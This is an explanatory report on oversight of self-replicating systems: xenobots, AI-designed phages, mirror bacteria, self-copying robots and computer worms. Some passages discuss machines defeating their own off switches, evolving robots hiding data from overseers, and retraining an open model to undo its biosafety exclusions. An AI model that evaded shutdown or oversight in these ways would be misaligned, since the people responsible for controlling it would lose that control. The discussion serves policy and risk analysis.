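In *Biological Robots*, Blackiston, Kriegman and colleagues (2023) answered their critics in four separately signed commentaries, which do not entirely agree. Blackiston, who built all the xenobots in the dish, conceded the most. Blackiston wrote that the simplest designs are animal caps and that their ability to move was no discovery. Blackiston also called the replication "a fragile process" that worked only when the investigator carefully adjusted several conditions, and said the clusters were not organisms by any definition.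 Blackiston considered the use of familiar tissue as an engineering material to be new. Levin went further, claiming that frog cells freed from the rest of the embryo had shown abilities nobody would have predicted from the genome.

Publicity made the dispute worse. The University of Vermont announced in a press release that xenobots could find cells and build copies of themselves "again and again", but the longest run in the paper was four generations. Further down, the release quoted Kriegman as saying that the system normally dies out and is very hard to keep going. Blackiston complained that some news articles went further and credited the clusters with various degrees of cognition. Publishers sometimes refused to make corrections, so he had asked to have no part in several articles.

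Most of this argument is about novelty and vocabulary, and oversight doesn't require settling it. Xenobot offspring swim, gather cells and produce further offspring, so they meet even the strict test that a copy can help make more copies, at least for a few rounds. The sceptics are right that this particular kind of copying is not dangerous, because it works only under conditions that people carefully maintain. That dependence is also the best evidence that the xenobots were contained.

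### The argument over later versions

Most of the ethical debate has been about what xenobots might become. Coghlan and Leins wrote *Living robots* before xenobots could reproduce. They worried that someone might adapt later versions to deliver harmful agents, or make them in a garage. They also thought that long-lived or reproducing versions might damage the environment if they escaped, for example by interfering with the life cycles of natural organisms. Less than two years later, xenobots were copying themselves, though only in the limited way described above.

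The xenobot researchers and Lunshof accepted part of this in 2020. They thought anyone who wanted to release such constructs would first have to consider their lifespan, their ability to reproduce or mutate, and their effects on other species. They also thought longer-lived versions would need some kind of kill switch, but they considered the risk far lower than that from viruses, bacteria and gene drives (genetic elements that spread through a population by biasing inheritance), all of which are already good at reproducing in the wild.

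Levin repeated the comparison in 2023, after the replication result. Xenobots survive only in very specific environments, need people to make them and break down quickly, so they are much easier to contain than engineered microbes or crops. Levin added that abandoning the research would also have a downside, because learning how cells build shapes could help people with birth defects, injuries and cancer. Kriegman was more guarded about the benefits and wrote that xenobots "cannot solve any problems at all" yet. For Kriegman, the most pressing ethical concern was arguably the carbon footprint of the simulations.

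Levin's comparison is convincing for existing xenobots but less reassuring about future ones, because the researchers have discussed changing the features that make xenobots safe. In 2020 Kriegman and colleagues imagined xenobots with reproductive systems that could clean up waste at scale. The 2021 paper lists possible improvements, including more rounds of copying and the ability to build from simpler raw materials. Xenobots that could use simpler materials would depend less on a supply of embryonic cells, and that dependence is currently the main thing containing them. The paper also lists control over the speed and spread of replication, which would help with containment, but nobody has yet shown how to control either.

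Coghlan and Leins also asked whether later versions with nervous systems might become sentient, and whether that would give them moral status. In 2020, Lunshof did not think existing xenobots could be wronged. Kriegman wrote in 2023 that they had no known way of using their senses to guide their movement. *Wetware network-based AI* (2026) is more generous, crediting them with a form of memory and with behaviour that emerges from living tissue without a nervous system. If that view becomes more widely accepted, an animal-care committee might have to consider the xenobots themselves as well as the frogs they came from.

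*Motile Living Biobots Self‐Construct from Adult Human Somatic Progenitor Seed Cells* extends the work beyond frogs, describing self-moving clusters made from adult donors' airway cells, again with unmodified genes. Human cells raise questions of consent that frog cells do not. Using them might also require a biosafety committee's approval under the August 2026 draft, which covers work with cells taken directly from tissue if they may carry an infection. The review would then depend on what the donor's cells might carry rather than on what the cluster could do.

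### Proposals for biological robots

The fullest set of proposals, in *Ethics and responsibility in biohybrid robotics research* (Mestre, Astobiza and colleagues, 2024), covers the wider field of biohybrid robots, which combine living tissue with artificial parts. Mestre and colleagues searched the literature in May 2023 and found 1,648 publications on these robots. Only 11 used a word beginning with "ethic" in the title or abstract, and only five of those were relevant. The search would have missed any papers that discuss ethics only in the main text, but the subject was clearly not a priority.

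Mestre and colleagues consider existing research ethics rules necessary but not sufficient. They give the example of an imaginary device, made from invertebrate muscle, that removes microplastics from the sea. Its makers have ensured that it stays near where they release it and eventually degrades, but animals still eat it and it enters the food chain. It may cause ecological harm even though containment worked as planned. Someone who judges by consequences would weigh that harm against the harm of leaving the plastic in the water. Someone who believes that people must never damage the environment would reject the device whatever its benefits.

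Their recommendations are fairly modest. Laboratories would train their staff in responsible research, work with ethicists and add ethics statements to their papers, as many AI conferences already require. Universities would adapt their existing review boards to cover the field without adding much paperwork. Internationally, researchers and policymakers would agree on a common framework that gave the public a say and included risk assessments for each type of use.

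If the 2021 xenobot paper had included an ethics statement naming the reviewers and summarizing their conclusions, readers could have checked the university's claim. But a statement written at publication comes after the experiment, and none of these proposals defines the point at which a self-copying construct should need permission in advance.

A workable trigger for review could be any planned change that weakens built-in containment, such as a longer life, the ability to feed, or the ability to replicate using materials found outside the laboratory. It would apply whether researchers made the change by editing genes or by rearranging cells. It would cover little of the work in experiments like those of 2021, except perhaps the search for a longer-lasting shape. Universities could adopt this trigger without a change in the law. NIH's draft policy would let institutions give their biosafety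 committees responsibilities beyond the research the policy covers.

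## What limits have scientists set on AI-designed viruses and mirror-image life?

Xenobots could multiply only while people supplied them with cells. Researchers have faced harder decisions about two other kinds of replicator, and in both cases they set limits that no law required. A team at Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a non-profit research organization in California, used AI to design viruses that infect bacteria, but kept more dangerous viruses out of the AI's training data. A larger international group asked that nobody make mirror-image bacteria.

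### Viruses written by a language model

A genome language model learns patterns in DNA much as a chatbot learns patterns in text, and can then write new sequences. In *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, King, Driscoll and colleagues (2026) used two such models, Evo 1 and Evo 2, to write complete genomes for bacteriophages (phages), viruses that infect bacteria. According to The New York Times (2026), the team built and tested 285 of the designs, and 16 produced working viruses.

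These phages are AI-designed replicators in a stronger sense than xenobots, because a phage passes its AI-written genome to its offspring. Some of the phages also evolved during the experiments through recombination and mutation, which probably helped them infect bacteria that had become resistant to the natural virus.

The team's main protection was its choice of virus and host. It started from ΦX174, a very well-studied phage, and grew the new versions in a harmless laboratory strain of *E. coli*. Phages like these can reproduce only inside certain bacteria, so they cannot spread by infecting human cells.

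The developers had also excluded all viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes people, other animals, plants and fungi, from the models' training data. In earlier tests, Evo 2 could not design such viruses. King and colleagues wrote that they had worked at the biosafety level appropriate for phages and harmless bacteria, with some extra precautions. They advised other teams designing whole genomes to consult safety and security professionals throughout a project.

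In Science Media Centre Spain's *AI designs functional bacteriophages from scratch*, Juli Peretó, a biochemist at the University of Valencia, said the precautions went beyond what the law requires. Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security also praised the decision to leave out some viruses, but told The New York Times that developers "don't get any guidance from anywhere on what they should be doing".

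Some biologists think the achievement sounds more novel than it was. The models had extra training on about 15,000 relatives of ΦX174, and even one of the more unusual phages was about 93 per cent similar to known genomes. In *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?*, eukaryote (2026), a blogger with an academic background in phages, answers "not really" but still wants researchers to stop. The similarity is reassuring because the behaviour of natural relatives is a reasonable guide to what the new phages will do. A more original design would be harder to assess in advance.

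Safety also depends on more than whether a virus harms people. Víctor de Lorenzo, another scientist quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, pointed out that the same method could produce viruses that attack beneficial bacteria.

### Whether the limits would hold

Evo 2 is an open-weight model, so other people can train it further. In a commentary published with the phage paper, Hanke and a Johns Hopkins colleague, Thomas Inglesby, called the exclusion of training data "commendable" but warned that retraining could partly undo it. According to Kovac in *AI just created a virus not found in nature and scientists are worried*, they said nobody knew how easy this would be or how much ability it would restore.

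Some evidence suggests they are right. In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) describe a test by some of their own group in which retraining made Evo 2 better at predicting the sequences of human viruses. Predicting sequences is easier than designing a virus that works, so the test doesn't show how dangerous a retrained model would be.

Brian Hie, who leads the Stanford laboratory, accepts that people could misuse modified versions. In Stanford University's *AI designs a novel E. coli killer* (2026), he gave several reasons for keeping the model open. He argued that natural pathogens are a greater risk because they are easier to obtain and produce, and that developers can build safety checks into AI, whereas evolution has none. He also said that open access speeds up research, including work on pandemic defences.

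The first reason is plausible for now, but natural pathogens will exist whether or not the model is open, so the model should be judged by how much risk it adds. The second is weak for an open-weight model, because users can retrain it and the developers cannot recall the copies. Hie also told Simmons, in *In A World First, Scientists Used AI To Generate A Genome*, that other groups might be less thoughtful about safety, which is a good argument for rules that do not depend on each laboratory's judgement.

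Jordi García Ojalvo, a systems biologist at Pompeu Fabra University, was less worried. Most of the designs failed, and researchers had to test each one in the laboratory. But a low success rate mostly makes the work slower and more expensive, and the rate may improve. In Scientific American's *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. Should they be?*, Allison Berke of the research organization RAND said that nobody has a good sense of how quickly the ability to design viruses with AI is developing.

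Inglesby and Hanke wrote that using AI to generate genomes for pathogens that infect people, animals or plants "should not be pursued", as quoted in CIDRAP's *AI-created bacteriophage overcame resistant bacterial strains, but experts emphasize need for safeguards*. They did not ask researchers to stop designing phages. Their commentary appeared in August 2026, eleven months after the team had posted a preliminary version of the paper. By then, people had adapted the open model for other tasks. As with the H5N1 papers, the main public argument over safeguards came too late to affect the first release.

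### Controlling data and DNA orders

If retraining can undo an exclusion, one response is to make the data needed for retraining harder to get. To do this, Bloomfield and colleagues propose five biosecurity data levels. The name is similar to the biosafety levels used for laboratories, but the two scales do not correspond.

| Data level | What the data could teach a model | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
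| 0 | Anything not listed below, which covers most biological data | Open |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, with records of use |
| 2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics cross between species or avoid detection | Users must also prove their identity |
| 3 | What makes human viruses spread, cause disease or resist treatment | Approval for each use, inside a secure computing system |
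| 4 | What makes potential pandemic viruses worse than their natural forms | Advance screening and the closest monitoring |

Researchers would run their software inside the secure systems and take away only results that had passed a check. An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the rules, which would cover privately funded scientists as well as those with government grants. Researchers would get decisions by a fixed deadline and could appeal them. The restrictions would not apply to data on a pathogen causing a serious current outbreak, when fast sharing matters most.

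The proposal covers only newly created data, so it would not stop anyone from retraining a model on virus genomes that are already public. It would do more to control future experiments that link genetic changes to how a virus behaves, which Bloomfield and colleagues expect to be especially useful to a model. They acknowledge that this is an assumption. If models can learn enough from genome sequences alone, the levels would need revision. Some models already use only sequences to predict how well viruses will reproduce.

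Another check is possible when someone turns a design into DNA. Most laboratories order long pieces of DNA from specialist companies, many of which voluntarily check both the sequence and the customer. In 2025, however, Microsoft researchers found that screening software missed some AI-designed versions of toxic proteins. Scientific American reported that the software's suppliers quickly issued updates to reduce the problem.

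Screening works best when an order resembles something already known to be dangerous. The new phages would be easy to recognize as relatives of ΦX174, but a less familiar design might not resemble anything on a list. Hanke described the problem to The New York Times by asking, "What is the risk of what I've never seen before?" Checking customers helps because the company can do it without understanding the sequence.

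Voluntary screening also leaves a gap when suppliers choose not to screen. INHR's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* (2025) called for national policies covering DNA manufacturers, their customers and the makers of benchtop machines that laboratories can use to produce their own DNA. It also asked governments to consider limiting access to the weights of some models trained on large amounts of sensitive biological data. Organizations in the United States, China, Russia and India endorsed these nonbinding recommendations.

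### Why mirror bacteria might spread

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a pair of hands. Living things build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed units. A mirror bacterium would have all of these reversed. Nobody has made one, and it could not evolve from ordinary life because all the complex molecules would have to reverse at once. Glickstein (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, estimates that scientists might be able to develop mirror life in 10 to 30 years.

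Immune systems recognize microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they may fail to recognize mirror-image molecules. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) cites experiments in which mirror proteins resisted the cutting that normally lets immune cells display pieces of an invader, and did not reliably trigger antibodies. A mirror bacterium that entered the body through a small wound might therefore multiply even if it had no special ability to cause disease, and it might do so in many species.

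Outside the body, natural phages could not infect mirror bacteria, and many microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to digest them. But mirror bacteria would find less to eat, since many nutrients would have the wrong handedness. Adamala and colleagues think that nutrients with no handedness are still plentiful enough in many environments to support growth.

The outcome depends on whether the bacteria would divide faster than they died. Suppose a cell divides at rate *g* and dies at rate *d*. Its chance of dividing before it dies is *g*/(*g* + *d*), and each division produces two cells, so:

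R = 2*g*/(*g* + *d*)

In a stable population, ordinary bacteria divide and die at the same rate, so R is 1. If a mirror version divided half as fast but died a quarter as fast, R would be 1.33 and the population would grow. If it divided a fifth as fast, with the same lower death rate, R would be 0.89 and the population would die out. These figures are illustrative. Researchers can study how immune systems respond to individual mirror molecules, but it would be hard to measure either rate in nature without making the organism.

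### What the 2024 group asked for

Adamala and colleagues concluded that nobody should create mirror organisms unless strong evidence emerged that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They asked for a ban on research with that goal, and for funders to say they would not support it. They also wanted to prevent the creation of a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins, and suggested monitoring purchases of some mirror-image DNA components.

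They did not make an exception for bacteria with built-in containment, because it mainly protects against accidents and they were also worried about misuse. Even if the bacteria never evolved a way around the containment, another person could deliberately remove it, which would be much easier than making the first mirror bacterium.

Several of the 38 signatories were arguing against their own earlier plans. Some had received a $3 million US government grant in 2019 to design and build mirror cells, according to Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*. Most of the group at first doubted that the danger was serious. They had little professional reason to exaggerate the risk, though their change of mind does not prove that the analysis is correct.

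Most of the disagreement has been about research that stops short of a living cell. Mirror molecules could serve as long-lasting drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China, whose laboratory makes such molecules, argued in *Nature* in 2025 against halting research on them. The 2024 group also wanted this research to continue, but some advances in it could eventually make a mirror cell easier to build. Two of the group's members acknowledged in Think Global Health that it was unclear what the rules on mirror genomes and proteins should be or how to enforce them.

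In February 2025, after a meeting at Asilomar, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement against creating mirror life unless research showed convincingly that it would not pose severe risks. Two members of one team wrote that, as far as the team knew, all work aimed at making mirror bacteria had stopped. They also announced further meetings in Paris, Manchester and Singapore, and an independent study by the US National Academies. But in July 2026, *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) reported that preventing mirror life was proving harder than one might expect.

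That month's US funding ban, which covers creating mirror organisms, was a more concrete step, but it does not apply to funders in other countries or companies without federal funding.

### Restricting or refraining

The phage team built its viruses, while the mirror-life group advised against making mirror bacteria, but their reasons were compatible. The phages had close natural relatives, a narrow range of hosts and a possible use against drug-resistant infections. Mirror bacteria would have no natural relatives to compare them with and might infect many species. Adamala and colleagues also saw little benefit in making them, because chemists can produce useful mirror molecules without living cells.

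The mirror-life researchers also gave up relatively little by refraining, since their goal was distant and they could keep working on the molecules. Excluding viruses from Evo 2 has a more immediate drawback, because a model that knows little about human viruses is less useful for studying them. Technical difficulty also helps enforce the mirror-life limit, as even a determined laboratory could not yet make the organism. Anyone who can download and retrain Evo 2 can already try to undo its limit, whereas the agreement on mirror life will face a comparable test only when a laboratory is close to being able to break it.

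## What rules have been proposed for robots that build copies of themselves?

Engineers began proposing limits on self-copying robots decades ago, but no robot can yet spread by itself. The proposals, like those for mirror bacteria, mostly concern things that nobody has built. Every robot that has copied itself, or come close, has relied on complicated parts that people made.

### What people had to supply

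| System | What the machines did | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Lego robots, Johns Hopkins, early 2000s | Joined a few sections into a copy | Preassembled sections and a marked-out floor |
| Molecubes, Cornell, 2005 | A four-cube robot built another | Motorized cubes, placed within reach, and power |
| Robot evolution project, Bristol, 2019 | Printed and assembled bodies designed by software | Processors, batteries, sensors, motors and the factory |
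| Modular swarm, MIT, 2022 | Built a copy in simulation | Structural blocks, motors, grippers and batteries |
| "Robot metabolism", Columbia, 2025 | Joined into larger robots and added spare modules | Bar-shaped modules with motors and batteries |

Outside the laboratory, the reproduction number, R, would be zero for all of these robots, because they would find no motorized cubes to build copies from. That could change if such modules became common. The Columbia robots could take modules from other robots as well as pick up loose ones, so machines already in use might become a supply of parts.

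Eiben, Ellers and colleagues point out in *Robot Evolution* (2021) that the Molecubes could not evolve because they made identical copies. In the Bristol project, software mixes or alters the digital descriptions of existing robots, and robot arms assemble the offspring from printed and ready-made parts. These robots are AI-designed in a way that the Molecubes are not, but they need a separate factory to reproduce.

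Central control is another barrier in the MIT system. *Self-replicating hierarchical modular robotic swarms* (Abdel-Rahman, Cameron and colleagues, 2022) describes a central computer that works out how many robots a job needs, given a limited stock of parts. Each robot gets one task at a time, and only at a pickup station, where it also recharges. A robot that wandered off would soon have no instructions, power or parts. But the team chose this arrangement to keep the robots simple, and expects larger swarms to need decentralized control.

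Schranz, Umlauft and colleagues (2020) found in *Swarm Robotic Behaviors and Current Applications* that many industrial projects still used central control, partly because the behaviour of a true swarm is hard to predict. But they describe the goal of self-reproduction as removing the need for a human engineer to make new robots, which would also remove a safeguard.

### Controls for a factory on the Moon

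In the summer of 1980, a NASA study team designed a replicator that would need far less human help. A 100-ton "seed" factory would mine the Moon, make useful products and build more factories. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) describes the team's ideas for stopping the growth. Each factory's instructions could set a maximum number of copies and generations, and people on Earth could cut the power with a signal over a special channel. The team thought this would be easier than controlling living things, because a factory's power comes from central equipment while an organism produces energy in every cell.

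Von Tiesenhausen's (1982) companion memorandum for NASA, *Management and Control of Self-Replicating Systems*, added a level of control above the individual factories. This level would track the number of factories, stop growth at the planned capacity and reprogram any factory with copying errors.

The 1980 team was less confident about smaller replicators, weighing between about 100 kilograms and 10 tonnes, because a large population of them might be almost impossible to control. One suggestion was to build predator machines to take them apart. The team argued that a steady supply of predators could control an exponentially growing population if they destroyed replicators much faster than the replicators could copy themselves.

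The predators would work only if they started early enough. Suppose *N* replicators each make *r* copies a day, and *P* predators each dismantle *k* machines a day. The population shrinks only while *rN* is less than *kP*. If the replicators double every 30 days, *r* is about 0.023. Ten predators that each dismantle one machine a day could then shrink a population of 400, but a population of 500 would keep growing. The team recognized that building in limits from the start would be easier.

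The team also asked how simple a machine could be and still find and defeat its own off switch. It concluded that the machine would at least need to be able to form new concepts, inspect itself, write its own programs and rebuild itself, but did not know whether these abilities would be enough. A factory that repairs itself would need some of them anyway, and AI models can now write programs, so these requirements exclude fewer machines than they did in 1980.

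*To Evolve or Not to Evolve* (Ellery and Eiben, 2019) proposes several overlapping barriers for Ellery's lunar replicator. People could withhold salt supplied from Earth and certain metals that the machines would get from a central supply near the Moon's south pole. The machines' control circuits would be unable to learn, and the machines could receive messages but not send them to one another. Error-correcting codes would repair mistakes in the copied instructions so that the machines could not evolve.

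The strictest option was to make every replicator in a central plant, but that would give up exponential growth, the main reason to use replicators. In Ellery and Eiben's example, each machine makes two more per generation, and there are about two million after 13 generations. Ellery and Eiben therefore relied mainly on the two supply cut-offs and the error correction, which would still let the machines copy themselves.

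### Grey goo and the Foresight guidelines

K. Eric Drexler warned in the 1986 book *Engines of Creation* that tiny self-replicating artificial "bacteria" might outcompete real ones and reduce the living world to dust within days, a scenario that became known as "grey goo". Robert Freitas made an early attempt to quantify the danger in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* (2000), and called for an international moratorium on non-biological replicators that could forage for their own materials.

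The Foresight Institute, which Drexler had founded, took a less restrictive approach. In 1999 it held a workshop to draft guidelines for molecular nanotechnology, the proposed manufacture of products with molecular precision. The June 2000 version stated that "Artificial replicators must not be capable of replication in a natural, uncontrolled environment." A machine could survive outdoors and still comply, as long as it could not copy itself there.

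The guidelines suggested several kinds of built-in containment. A replicator might need a "vitamin" that does not exist in nature, or stop working on a set date. It might also depend on instructions broadcast from outside, so that an escaped machine would have the equipment to build a copy but not the instructions. If a replicator carried its own instructions, encrypting them would mean that any copying error made them unreadable, so the replicator would be much less likely to evolve. Replicators would also leave audit trails so that people could trace them.

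The group did not endorse a treaty. It warned that even a 99.99 per cent effective ban would leave the technology to the few who ignored the ban. But those people could ignore voluntary guidelines just as easily.

Many scientists doubted there was anything to regulate. The Royal Society's *Nanotechnology offers benefits but risks must be assessed* (2003) reported that many participants at a workshop thought self-replicating nanorobots were probably physically impossible. The full study, which the society published with the Royal Academy of Engineering in July 2004, concluded that such machines were too far off to concern regulators. It focused more on whether nanoparticles already in production could harm people's health.

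Drexler (2004), in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, also called the scenario an "obsolete distraction", but for a different reason. Drexler still thought runaway replication was physically possible, but argued that nobody would have a reason to do the difficult work of building a free-living replicator, because a desktop factory that could not copy itself would make products more simply and efficiently. Drexler thought the main danger was what people might deliberately do with powerful technology.

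This argument is good for desktop manufacturing but weaker where copying is the reason to build the machine, as with the lunar factory and the MIT swarm. In simulations of one building task, the swarm's best mixtures of robots did between 9 and 80 per cent more work per robot than a single assembler. The argument also does not cover someone who wants to cause harm. Jacobstein (2006) accepted in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* that a sophisticated group of terrorists might manage to build a free-living replicator, though with considerable difficulty.

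### Keeping reproduction in one place

The Foresight guidelines discouraged evolution, but some roboticists want to use it so that robots could adapt to places people cannot easily reach, such as deep mines, the seafloor and other planets. Eiben and colleagues call this "second order engineering", because people would design the process that designs the robots. Reviewers would have to consider what later generations might become as well as what the present robots can do.

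Eiben and colleagues describe three risks. Robots might multiply until they used up local space, energy or materials. They might evolve harmful ways to do their assigned task, such as taking houses apart for the stone or cutting up car tyres for the rubber. Finally, they might become so capable that they ended up arranging people's lives. Overcrowding would require many robots, but a single robot that had evolved harmful behaviour could injure somebody.

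One practical proposal is to let robots reproduce only in one central facility, or a few. Staff could count the robots, limit daily production and test each new robot before releasing it. Because each design would first exist as a digital file, staff could also reject an unsafe one before the machines built it. A kill switch would stop all reproduction.

The daily limit would prevent exponential growth, because the number of new robots would no longer depend on the number of parents. If a facility makes *b* robots a day and each lasts *L* days on average, the population levels off at *bL*. Five robots a day with an average life of 200 days would give a population of about 1,000. The population could still grow if the robots evolved to last longer, so staff would have to track both lifespans and the number of robots built.

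The kill switch that Ellery and Eiben describe would stop reproduction but leave existing robots working. That is acceptable if the danger is overcrowding, but a harmful robot would need its own off switch.

Eiben and colleagues also suggest using simulations to predict how the robots will evolve, and designing robots that have no goal of reproducing independently. They acknowledge that accurate prediction is not currently possible. Evolution could also change a robot's goals, so staff would need to check the goals of every new robot.

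Eiben and colleagues consider several ways evolving robots might get around the controls. They think it very unlikely that robots would find a way to reproduce outside the facility, and would guard against it by controlling the supply of an essential ingredient. They think it more likely that robots would stop sharing data about what they were doing. A compulsory recorder, like the ones in aircraft, would partly solve that problem.

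The last way depends on human feelings. If people gave extra energy to robots with big eyes or pleasant sounds, or let them reproduce more often, those features would spread. Staff might then hesitate to use the kill switch. Some might also see the robots as a form of life and question whether it was right to shut down their evolution. Eiben and colleagues take this question seriously and note that it could limit the controls people can use.

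They also want someone who understands the process to be accountable for what the robots do, but they admit that nobody yet understands robot evolution well enough to fully meet that condition.

The central facility is the strongest of these safeguards because it would still limit numbers if the predictions were wrong or the robots' goals had changed. It would keep evolution in what Müller and colleagues (2026) called a "breeder" setting, with people in charge of reproduction. It adds little burden at present, since evolved robots already need a factory, but it would have drawbacks later in the remote places where the robots might be most useful. A facility on another planet would be as hard to reach as the robots themselves, and its kill switch might depend on a radio link.

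### Whether any of the rules took effect

None of these proposals appears to have become binding. By 2006 the Foresight guidelines were largely scorecards on which researchers, companies and governments could rate their own compliance from 0 to 5. Jacobstein acknowledged that openly discussing long-term risks and possible regulation had "made acceptance difficult". The 2006 draft still described laboratory certification, surprise inspections and penalties as future possibilities.

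A 2003 US law ordered a study of whether self-replicating nanoscale machines needed standards or guidelines, but no binding rules on them followed. From 2005, the Foresight Institute took part in international standards work on nanotechnology. According to the institute's *Foresight’s Standards for Molecular Nanosystems*, the four working groups dealt with terminology, measurement, health and environmental safety, and materials.

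Freitas and Merkle predicted in 2004 that governments everywhere would almost certainly regulate artificial replicators very tightly. More than twenty years later, no government is known to have a law specifically for self-copying robots, probably in large part because there are no robots that could spread.

General machinery law covers some of the risks. A new European Union regulation, due to apply from January 2027, sets limits on machines with "self-evolving" behaviour, meaning behaviour that changes through machine learning. These machines must stay within their defined task and area of movement, and people must be able to correct them at any time. The regulation also applies to companies that make machines for their own use, so a firm would have to comply even if it never sold the copies.

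Under the regulation, a manufacturer can assess one design and then produce many identical machines. This would be harder with evolved robots, because a new body could require a new assessment. The regulation is meant to prevent injuries and other direct harm, and it does not limit how many copies a machine may make. It also exempts machinery built specially for research and used temporarily in laboratories, which probably includes most robots that have copied themselves so far.

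New EU liability rules cover products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. Courts deciding whether a product was defective can consider its ability to learn or acquire new features after sale. The rules do not specifically address robots built by other robots, though the company running the process would be the most obvious one to hold responsible.

In the United States, companies generally do not need government approval for a new industrial robot, although employers must keep their workplaces safe. The main international safety standard for industrial robots, revised in 2025, is also about protecting people who work near them.

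A private self-replicating factory on the Moon would need more government supervision than one in a warehouse on Earth. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty requires governments to authorize and continually supervise what their companies do in space. A government would therefore have to approve the first factory, but the treaty does not limit how many copies that factory could build.

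## How did computing come to handle research on viruses and worms?

Computer programs have been spreading by copying themselves since the 1970s, which no robot has yet done. Computing never developed an equivalent of the NIH Guidelines or the local committees that apply them. Early researchers asked permission from whoever ran the machines, and most of the later norms came out of accidents and arguments.

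### A worm with an emergency stop

In the late 1970s, John Shoch and Jon Hupp of Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) wrote programs that spread across the centre's network of more than 100 computers and put idle machines to work. *The "Worm" Programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1982) explains that this depended on the trust of colleagues whose machines the worms would enter. A worm could move only to an idle machine that accepted its request. The worms also had no software for writing to a local disk, so they could not damage anyone's files.

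One night the researchers left a small worm running. By morning dozens of machines, some of them in locked rooms, had crashed. When someone restarted one, the worm loaded itself onto it and crashed it again. Shoch and Hupp suspected that a copy of the worm had become corrupted as it moved between machines.

The researchers had prepared for this because of what they called an "ill-formed but very real concern". They sent a special message across the network to stop every worm. All of the worms stopped, leaving 100 dead machines around the building. The researchers later added a "worm watcher", a separate program that kept a log and could shut down any worm that grew too large. After the early tests, the worms ran without trouble, one of them for more than a month.

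The emergency stop worked because Xerox controlled the whole network and every surviving copy still responded to the signal. A copy damaged in a different way might not have responded.

### Cohen's experiments

In November 1983 Fred Cohen, a graduate student at the University of Southern California, planned a demonstration for a security seminar. He wanted to show that a program could spread between users by inserting itself into other programs. Leonard Adleman, who taught the seminar, suggested calling such a program a "virus".

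Administrators gave permission within a week, and Cohen ran five trials on a shared computer. As precautions, he triggered each infection by hand, recorded the spread, encrypted the code and cleaned the files afterwards (Cohen 1984, *Experiments with Computer Viruses*). The virus did no damage, but it gave Cohen full control of the system in less than an hour in every trial.

When the administrators heard the results, they banned all further security experiments on the system, including some that might have improved its defences. At another facility, Cohen negotiated for months and offered to let the staff oversee everything, but the security officer would not read the proposals. Administrators there also refused to share anonymized logs, which would have let Cohen study the threat without running a virus.

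Others were more willing. In July 1984 Cohen got two weeks on a computer set aside for the experiment, with its own disk and accounts, and showed the result to about ten people, including administrators and security officers. In August another group let him measure how users shared programs. An infected ordinary user would have passed a virus to an average of 5 others on one system and 24 on another. These figures resemble the reproduction number, R, though they exclude users who shared nothing. A few people did most of the sharing, so protecting them would have slowed a virus considerably.

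Cohen argued that bans stop only the people who obey them. That was a good reason to allow the measurements and the tests on a dedicated machine, which put almost nobody at risk. The administrators had a better case against more trials on a shared system. Cohen reports that they consented to the first trials, but not that the users did, and the virus entered the users' files. The later tests suggest that both sides could have agreed to use an isolated machine much sooner. Money was also scarce. The US National Science Foundation turned down Cohen's 1987 request for funding to study countermeasures, according to Lemos (2003), in *Cohen and other pioneers*.

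### The Morris worm

On 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm on the Internet without asking the people who ran the network. The Internet then connected about 60,000 computers, mainly for research. By the next morning the worm had infected thousands of them.

The usual figure of 6,000 computers infected by the worm is poorly supported. *Computer Security* (1989), a report by GAO, the investigative arm of Congress, traces it to an estimate that the worm had reached 10 per cent of the machines at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which somebody then applied to the whole Internet. A Harvard researcher who surveyed users put the number between 1,000 and 3,000, and the cost between $100,000 and $10 million. The worm destroyed no files but slowed machines until they were unusable.

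Morris apparently had nothing like PARC's emergency stop. When he saw what was happening, he and a friend sent an anonymous message explaining how to kill the worm, but the network was so clogged that it arrived too late. Many sites protected themselves by disconnecting, which also cut them off from news of the repairs. University experts cleared the worm from most sites within two days, though some sites were still disconnected a month later.

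No federal law dealt specifically with viruses or worms, and GAO doubted that existing laws would cover every case. Prosecutors charged Morris under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, and a jury convicted him. Prosecutors sought the maximum sentence of five years in prison and a $250,000 fine, the Roanoke Times (1990) reported, but the judge imposed three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a $10,050 fine. An appeals court upheld the conviction in 1991, ruling that the government had to prove Morris meant to enter the computers without authorization but not that he meant to cause damage. A researcher whose worm escaped from an experiment on somebody else's network therefore could not use good intentions as a defence.

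Cornell's panel of inquiry found that Morris had acted alone and with reckless disregard for the likely consequences. It rejected the idea that he had done a service by exposing weaknesses, since experts already knew that the software had many. But it was more sympathetic about his failure to report the flaws he had found. According to *Cornell Panel Concludes Morris Responsible For Computer Worm* (Meredith, 1989), the panel concluded that "there were no clear ground rules" and that Morris's teachers and fellow students had given him no clear guidance.

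### CERT and coordinated disclosure

DARPA had funded the Internet's forerunner, and two of the agency's staff spent 72 hours answering questions and coordinating the response to the worm. One of them, William Scherlis, then proposed a permanent team. According to Claims Journal's *Carnegie Mellon Team has Fought Computer Viruses Since 1988* (2015), the agreement to set it up at Carnegie Mellon University came on 14 November, twelve days after the worm's release. DARPA (1988) announced the Computer Emergency Response Team in December. Its coordination centre, now known as CERT/CC, began with five people and could call on more than 100 outside specialists. It had no power to give orders, so it depended on network managers' trust.

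One of its jobs was to handle reports of security flaws, and events that autumn had shown why this was needed. In October 1988 the University of California, Berkeley, openly posted a repair for a flaw in its version of the Unix operating system. The post revealed the flaw to attackers before companies that sold systems with the same flaw had prepared repairs. Over the next two months, intruders used it to enter computers at several sites, including Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which was still waiting for one company's repair.

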